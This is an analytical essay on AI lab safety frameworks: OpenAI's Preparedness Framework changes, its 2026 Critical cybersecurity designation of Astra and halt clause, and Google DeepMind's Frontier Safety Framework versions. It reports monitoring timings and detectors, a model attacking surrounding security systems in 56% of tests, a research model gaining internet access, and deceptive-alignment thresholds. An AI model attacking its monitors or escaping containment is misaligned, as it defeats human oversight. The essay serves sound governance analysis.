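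OpenAI said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and Zvi accepted that change. He objected strongly to the treatment of autonomy. The beta rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction. OpenAI now considered the threat models for this too immature for a Tracked Category. Zvi replied that autonomy was advancing rapidly, and that the risk exists even if nobody can measure it yet. He wanted OpenAI to set thresholds anyway and judge them qualitatively until it had better tests.

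Moving replication out of the tracked list was a relaxation, because OpenAI no longer had a rule requiring it to contain a model that could replicate itself. OpenAI would presumably answer that a threshold nobody can test is of little use, and it did say that replication could become a Tracked Category later. But the criteria combine how dangerous an ability is with how well testers can measure it, so an extremely dangerous ability can fail them because it is hard to measure.

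OpenAI also dropped "unknown unknowns", its standing search for dangers it hadn't thought of. Zvi considered this a serious loss, since a company that waits until it can describe a threat will respond too late to the ones it failed to imagine. AI Lab Watch welcomed the change because, in its view, the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Both can be right, since the aim was sensible but rating unknown dangers on a scorecard was a strange way to pursue it.

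OpenAI made self-improvement, formerly part of model autonomy, its own category because a rapid acceleration in AI progress would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. A model is now High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024.

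OpenAI calls the fivefold speedup a "lagging indicator". In its example, each generation takes four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. Zvi thought the number would be at least four, because each model would speed up work on the next. The superhuman scientist criterion is supposed to provide an earlier warning, but it is harder to meet than the beta's criterion, which was the ability to do AI research fully autonomously.

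### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and didn't make it a Research Category. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, its recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and didn't cover all of the company's safety work.

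Zvi accepted that this might be enough for the Medium level. But he saw no way for society to cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything. He guessed that persuasion had failed the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and he thought OpenAI had misapplied that criterion. People can usually correct a harm that develops slowly, but they may not want to if a model has persuaded them.

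Others worried about the timing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model, so a High rating would have required stronger safeguards. But the gap between Medium and High was very large. A model can write as well as a typical columnist and be nowhere near able to change a country's opinion, so the Medium ratings were little evidence that High was close.

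The best defence of the removal is that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks, as an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn. A company can't easily run a trial in which a model tries to swing an election, but it can watch for influence campaigns once people are using the model. AI Lab Watch also thought the removal was right, and was more concerned about models that manipulate or deceive than about models that change people's political views.

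Some of that concern survived in other parts of version 2. The beta had included tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. OpenAI now lists them under two Research Categories, deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". OpenAI completely dropped the risk of people using the model for mass persuasion. This relaxed the framework, because a model at the old High level for persuasion would no longer need any safeguards under it before release.

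OpenAI returned to the subject 408 days later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers. But the framework sets no risk levels for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind's framework does have a capability threshold for manipulation.

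### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The clause that drew the sharpest public criticism lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

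Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a LinkedIn message that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The conditions are meant to prevent this, and they would if everyone agreed on whose safeguards were stronger. But suppose two companies have similar clauses and each thinks the other is less careful. The first lowers its safeguards to a level it believes is still above the second's. The second disagrees, takes this as proof of recklessness, and lowers its own. Both could continue while believing they had kept their promises. Zvi wanted a trusted third party to check that the company making the adjustment had stronger protection, and he wanted OpenAI to name the rival.

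AI Lab Watch thought the clause was good on balance, though it didn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'. A company may be more willing to admit lowering its safeguards if its framework permits it. OpenAI also can't use the clause in secret without breaking the framework.

OpenAI may also be able to relax its safeguards less visibly. In a separate passage, it lists the risk from other companies' models among the things its Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not require an announcement. If the group judged a weaker safeguard "sufficient" because a similar model was already available elsewhere, OpenAI might not regard this as an adjustment.

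OpenAI also weakened or dropped other promises, which drew less attention. In the beta, it said qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations, but in version 2 it seeks outside evaluation if it decides a release warrants it. AI Lab Watch called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old promise. OpenAI dropped the rule about testing after each doubling of effective compute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, another promise that AI Lab Watch says OpenAI hadn't kept.

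### Whether the thresholds moved

OpenAI made its cybersecurity thresholds somewhat stricter, meaning that models would reach them sooner, and made its biology thresholds laxer in two respects.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Where the bar went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the use of relevant vulnerabilities | Probably slightly lower |
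| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software | Lower |
| Biology, High | Lets people with basic training create a threat, or lets an expert develop a novel one | Lets people with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Higher for novel threats |
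| Biology, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, lets anyone create a known one, or automates the whole process | The first and third of these | Higher for help to untrained people |

Zvi considered the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged". That is fair for High, where the new wording is vaguer and it is hard to tell whether anything moved. It seems wrong for Critical, which changed from breaking all software, something that may never be possible for any model, to breaking many hardened systems, which is much easier to imagine. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it described abilities that closely fit the newer wording.

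Zvi also thought that OpenAI had strengthened the biology thresholds, and the fixed 2021 baseline supports that view. But in the beta, OpenAI treated even a weak novel threat as High because it could be an early sign of worse ones, and version 2 has no equivalent threshold. In version 2, a model that could guide a complete beginner also counts as High instead of Critical, so OpenAI would no longer need special safeguards while developing it.

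Both versions left unclear how many novices a model must enable to make a weapon before it reaches High in biology. AI Lab Watch asked whether 0.01% of novices would be enough, or whether it had to be all of them. OpenAI soon had to apply the threshold without an answer.

### The High threshold in use

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast more specifically that upcoming models would reach High in biology, a level that o3, the company's leading reasoning model, had not reached. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no exact date, but its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some of o3's successors to reach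 that level.

The forecast came true in 29 days. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* notes that this was the first such designation. A month is a short lead, and OpenAI may well have had early test results when it made the forecast. OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for longer than the month's notice it gave the public, and had already tried early versions of them on models such as o3.

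Those safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, an outside organisation, also tested the model's biological abilities and tried to get around its protections. Heidecke had told Axios in June that the systems for preventing misuse needed "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. His remark explains what OpenAI meant by "sufficiently minimize" better than anything in the framework does, though he made it in an interview and it was not a commitment.

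OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, writing in its system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 eight weeks earlier, but Anthropic's policy required it. Under version 2, OpenAI's advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. None of these options quite describes treating a model as High because it is unclear whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote the practice down in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

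In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised this as a model for other developers. It counts in OpenAI's favour, since a literal reading of the threshold would have let the company wait for proof. But it also raises a problem for the criteria. OpenAI tracked biology partly because it considered the risk measurable, and left replication out partly because its threat models were immature. In June, it acknowledged that its biology assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and within 93 days of publishing version 2, it was relying on caution in biology too.

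OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, for the same stated reason. In August 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology, and by then in cybersecurity as well. The threshold had served its main purpose of making OpenAI put safeguards in place before release. But it could no longer show how much more dangerous one model was than the last, and OpenAI had removed the only levels below it. The next threshold was Critical, for which OpenAI had not yet specified any safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it in cybersecurity while version 2 was still in force.

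## OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, reached in 2026

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and developing working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The model must be able to do this without human intervention, for flaws of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

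OpenAI described the safeguards it would need for models at High and gave examples in an appendix, but it offered nothing comparable for Critical cybersecurity. The only instruction for that level in its table of thresholds is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

The clause requires a halt, but OpenAI can end it by deciding what the standards are, and it doesn't have to publish them or let anyone outside the company check them. The general rule that Critical models need safeguards during development partly makes up for this. Together, the rules require OpenAI to stop, work out which safeguards a Critical model needs, and put them in place before continuing.

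Readers of the table could see in April 2025 that the Critical safeguards were missing, because OpenAI had stated the gap in its own rule. The company had some warning that time was short in February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra came to the edge of Critical about six months later.

### August 2026

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told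 the administration that it planned to delay the release.

On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested the safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI attributed the new urgency to the Hugging Face security incident and the evidence about Astra. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

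The dates suggest that the two-week pause was not an application of the halt clause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so unless it was rounding up, the pause had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI tied a narrower measure directly to the Critical finding, a pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

OpenAI also said that its new monitoring uses detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about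 an hour after the system first flagged it.

This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. The share varied a lot between kinds of work and did not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Still, the extra computing was substantial, and a reader of version 2 could not have anticipated it. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

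OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it. On 1 September it formally designated Astra Critical.

### The evidence for the designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

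Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

This evidence is much stronger than what OpenAI had when it first treated a model as High in biology, because testers can safely let a model break into a browser on a machine they own. That is probably why OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the threshold to believing that Astra had met it. Cybersecurity was a good choice by the framework's criterion that a risk should be measurable, even though scores on one of the standard tests were already too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

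The published evidence covers a little less than the definition requires. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, although the V8 results strengthen the case. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as no person guiding each step, which is looser. If these differences matter, OpenAI applied the level slightly early, which is a safer mistake than applying it late.

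In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Its evidence included misuse tests with jailbreaks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI had classifiers as a backup and initially planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Version 2 sets no limit on how many failures are acceptable, so readers can't tell whether the improved safeguards met the standard.

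OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model would also avoid these attacks if it recognised that the opportunity was a test.

### The halt clause compared with what OpenAI did

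The table sets version 2 beside OpenAI's conduct.

| Point | Version 2 | What OpenAI did | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | A halt when a model reaches Critical; extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that it will | Acted once it could not rule out Critical, 25 days before the designation | Earlier than the halt clause required |
| What must stop | "Further development" | Paused some Astra work and held back its largest run; other Astra work continued | Less than a full halt |
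| When work may resume | Once OpenAI has specified Critical standards | Restarted the large run after setting new requirements | Probably met, but outsiders can't check |
| Protection during development | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment training | More detailed than anything in version 2; OpenAI judges whether it is enough |
| Place for the new standards | An updated framework, which OpenAI expected to publish first | Described them in separate posts | Expectation not met |

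Journalists described the duty in milder terms than the framework, which uses the word "halt" in its table. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and Fortune wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing.

OpenAI could argue that the condition for a halt never held, because it had already decided on stricter standards when it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. But the clause would then have almost no effect, since a company could always delay the designation until its standards were ready. The argument also fits poorly with a framework that asks for additional safeguards as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

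A better argument is that a complete halt might have delayed the safeguards, because training Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions is also development. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure environments. The clause made no exception for such work, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't thought through what a halt would involve.

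Version 2 calls for a halt until the standards exist, but OpenAI continued some of its Astra work during the weeks when it was defining its new security requirements. All of that work may already have met a standard good enough for a Critical model. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI published a description of its controls but not the standards themselves.

OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the halt clause better than its wording. It acted before it was sure, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and added protections that appear to be more than cosmetic. But OpenAI didn't mention the clause in any of its three posts from these weeks or explain why a partial pause was enough, though explaining this would have been easy.

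### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin was concerned that no single team still had a complete overview.

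OpenAI denied the main claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree that separate people lead the work on separate dangers, and they differ mainly over whether this arrangement is still a team. OpenAI's reply partly answers Constantin, since one executive oversees all of the work, but an executive with other duties may not fully replace a group that works only on these dangers.

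Neither arrangement would obviously violate version 2, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. If the Financial Times has the date right, OpenAI reorganised the work only about a week before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Staff still noticed the change in Astra's abilities and acted quickly, which is some evidence that the reorganisation hadn't disabled the process.

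### What version 2 foresaw and what it left open

OpenAI picked the right category in 2023, and its 2025 wording described the level well enough for testers to recognise when a model reached it. OpenAI also anticipated some of the sources of danger. In its notes on the Critical level, it listed its own infrastructure among the systems a model might hack. Under the High level, it warned that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Most of the measures it took in August addressed these risks.

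But the safeguards OpenAI attached to that warning started too late in a model's development. At the High level, it required safeguards against a misaligned model only before large-scale internal use, and training and testing can happen before then. This seems to be much of what OpenAI meant in August when it wrote that it needed an approach covering "all stages of the training process".

The larger omission was how to respond once a model reached Critical. It is hard to blame OpenAI for not designing safeguards in April 2025 for a model nobody had seen. A halt is also a sensible default, because a company that hasn't worked out what to do should stop. The excuse is weaker after February 2026, when OpenAI had a model at High and could have drafted standards for Critical. Instead, it worked out much of its response after it was already unclear whether a model had reached the threshold.

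### Writing the response afterwards

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, 31 days after it restarted its own large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

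*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training runs. Under the guidelines, the people responsible for a run write the case for it, covering the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI should also track whether models notice that they are being tested, which affects how much anyone should trust Astra's perfect score.

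These arrangements are stricter than version 2 in at least one way. A single worried executive can stop the run under the guidelines, but could be overruled under version 2, which lets OpenAI's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. However, all of these people work for OpenAI, and the company expects to keep changing the guidelines, which makes them a weaker commitment than a rule in its framework. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

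The guidelines came out during another pause. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It disclosed this on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at the research, internal use and release stages. No capability threshold seems to have been involved, and Version 2 has no comparable rule about when an incident should stop training.

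By November OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. If monitors detected that a model had reached the internet anyway, the job would stop automatically. OpenAI could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is not directly comparable with the hour given in August, which included the time needed to notice and investigate a problem. But OpenAI had moved from expecting staff to pause a run towards having the system do it.

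As of 5 December, OpenAI did not appear to have put any of this into a new framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the rewrite was already under way, and on 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include new rules for model behaviour and a tool for tracking and stopping AI jobs, but no new framework.

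Version 2 is therefore still in force, with the same instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified its standards. Readers have to piece together what OpenAI actually does with a Critical model from five posts published between August and November.

### Thresholds shared between developers

While OpenAI was still rewriting its own framework, it began to propose limits for the whole industry. It had already promised to advocate common international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to share a metric called perplexity as the proposal's unit of measurement.

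Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. If that probability rises to 1/5, the perplexity falls to 5.

A shared number is attractive after the trouble that companies have had with tests that models max out. Developers would need to use the same text and count words in the same way, but they wouldn't need to agree on what a mid-career engineer can do. However, perplexity doesn't measure danger. It is most informative about the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The runs that OpenAI paused in August used reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task like hacking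 without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity alone could easily miss another model like Astra, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, set out the fuller proposal on 30 November. Its first principle is that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that can change over time. Its second is that developers should pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, which essentially applies the Preparedness Framework to everyone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, adds that OpenAI wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model.

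OpenAI argues that developers should share the thresholds because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. If other developers accepted them, shared thresholds would be much better than version 2's clause on rivals' releases, because nobody would need to match a careless competitor.

For now, the proposal is less specific than the clause that Astra tested. In 2025 OpenAI described the Critical level but didn't specify the response. In November 2026 it named a possible metric and a subject for the first check, but not the level at which the check would apply or the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the thresholds eventually get numbers and an outside body to enforce them. But evolving limits can always be raised, and the proposal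 leaves open who would have the authority to refuse.

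## Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and each new version seems mainly to add to the last. The second added coverage of AI systems that deceive their developers, the third added manipulation, and the fourth added a set of lower thresholds. But Google also removed or softened several clauses, and it explained only some of those changes.

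### Version 1.0 and its forecast

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, defines seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route.

- **Autonomy:** acquiring resources and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity:** significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, or an expert to develop a new one.
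- **Cybersecurity:** fully automating attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enabling an amateur to carry out a severe attack, such as one on critical infrastructure.
- **Machine learning research:** speeding up AI research significantly, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or automating all of it at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Google aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". This is one of the few explicit forecasts in any company's framework, and it covers both Google's progress on the framework and the progress of its models. The launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

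Google met the deadline by its own account. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. But the launch post had promised "full" implementation, and version 1.0 never specified which safeguards went with which threshold. Google first recommended a security level for each CCL in version 2.0, released the same day as the progress report, so part of the plan for acting on test results came only when version 1.0 was being replaced.

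The other half of the forecast depends on when the risks came close. Google runs "early warning evaluations", and a model that reaches their alert threshold might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. By June 2025 Google had reported such an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro in cybersecurity, and in August it reported one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in CBRN weapons. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

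Google was therefore right about the order of events. The first alert came only about four months after the February announcement, so "well before" seems a little generous by that measure. The phrase seems fair for the cyber CCL, where the margin was at least nine months, since Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded a model from November 2025 and was still below that level.

Nobody outside Google can fully assess the forecast's accuracy, because Google rewrote the thresholds before the alerts came. The 2025 alerts used the wording of version 2.0. By then Google had already dropped the autonomy threshold, and it later dropped the threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations.

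### A warning that could come too late

In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the early warning tests so that a model passed them at least one such interval before reaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

With the smallest buffer Google allowed, a model that reaches a CCL at 600 units of effective compute triggers a warning if tested at 100 units or more. If Google tests it at 99 units, there is no warning, and the next test comes at 6 × 99 = 594 units. Effective compute can then grow by only about 1% before the model reaches the CCL. Under Anthropic's first policy, with its fourfold testing interval, the equivalent margin was about 50%.

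In the worst case, Google's rule would therefore have caught the model just in time, but left almost no time to prepare safeguards. A larger buffer would have solved this, but nobody knew how to measure one. In version 2.0, Google replaced the interval with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly".

### How the coverage changed

The table compares the four versions by domain. "Misuse" covers weapons, cyberattacks and, from version 3.0, manipulation.

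| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Two biological CCLs | One CCL for all CBRN weapons | Reworded around severe harm | Adds a lower, tracked level |
| Cyberattack | Two CCLs | Two, reworded | One | One |
| AI research | Two CCLs, the first at about 3x algorithmic progress | First CCL at about 2x AI progress | No number; safety cases for large internal uses | Safety cases for high-risk internal uses |
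| Autonomy and misalignment | One CCL, for self-replication | Replaced by two for deceptive alignment | Both "illustrative only" | One becomes a tracked level; the other goes |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory CCL | Unchanged |
| Security for misuse CCLs | Not assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+ |

*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on version 1.0, welcomed AI research as a separate category. It considered biological threats much scarier than chemical, radiological and nuclear ones but thought Google would have to check the other three too. In version 2.0, Google added those three and removed the threshold for helping experts create new biological threats. The replacement covers "low-resourced" actors, which might include an expert working alone, but it doesn't mention new threats.

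A footnote in version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains why Google dropped the autonomy threshold. Google believed that its new section on deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, covered most of the serious risk. It also thought that misuse of an autonomous model called for only fairly basic security and no special safeguards on release. The change was reasoned, but the autonomy threshold and the deceptive alignment section describe different abilities. A model might be able to rent servers and copy itself without being good at hiding its intentions.

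The new section had two levels. A model reaches the first when it is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google would respond by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when Google can't rule out the danger even with this monitoring. Google had no response for that level except further research.

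Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a threshold for manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. A model crosses the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. Google recommended only modest security for such a model, reasoning that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

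Google has put real work into measuring manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on the subject, more than on either cyberattack or CBRN weapons. That length suggests that Google found a way to study a danger that is difficult to test before release, though it doesn't guarantee that the tests are good.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) also wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, that Google had expanded its approach to misaligned models. This was true for models that can accelerate AI research, which now needed a safety case before large-scale use inside Google as well as before release. But Google weakened the older deceptive alignment thresholds, which it now called "illustrative only" and which had no rule about what level of risk was acceptable.

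### The AI research threshold

Google lowered the number in its first threshold for AI research from three to two, and later removed the number. The reduction may have barely tightened the threshold, because the three referred to algorithmic progress in version 1.0, whereas the two referred to AI progress as a whole in version 2.0, compared with 2020–2024. As in Anthropic's illustration, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would double the overall pace. This assumes that computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, and that "AI progress" means growth in effective compute, which Google didn't specify.

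Google also made a less visible change to the threshold's verb. Version 1.0 covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research if people used it widely. Google changed this to "can or has been used" in version 2.0, and since version 3.0 the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. Read literally, the threshold now applies only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's equivalent threshold also counts expected acceleration.

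Google can still get an earlier warning from its alert threshold, which may take into account how fast its own research is going. But the recommended response to the CCL is stronger protection against theft. A company that waits to add it until progress has accelerated may have left the model that caused the acceleration vulnerable to theft for months.

Google made the second research threshold stricter. At first, a model had to automate the whole research process for a fraction of what people cost to reach it. Since version 2.0, the model has only had to do so at a competitive cost. In version 3.0, Google changed "the whole pipeline" to the work of "any team" of its researchers on AI capabilities. It is unclear whether that means every team or just one, which would require much less automation.

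In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but said some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. A month later, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about itself. Since Google no longer gives a number, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the companies' research and how much from their definitions.

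### What the tracked levels imply

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduces Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark dangers that are "significant" but not "severe". There are two so far. One covers models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out CBRN attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers models that might get around human oversight.

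A tracked level concerns harm and calls for action even if the model never becomes more capable, whereas an alert threshold signals that the model may soon reach a CCL. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and must find it acceptable before releasing the model. Google doesn't need to write the full safety case that a CCL requires.

A model might be able to help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills twenty people but not one that kills thousands. If Google counts only the larger attack as severe, the model would have been below the CCL under version 3.0, and the framework would have treated its severe risk as acceptable. Google might still have added safeguards under its other policies. Version 3.1 itself requires Google to address the risk of the smaller attack.

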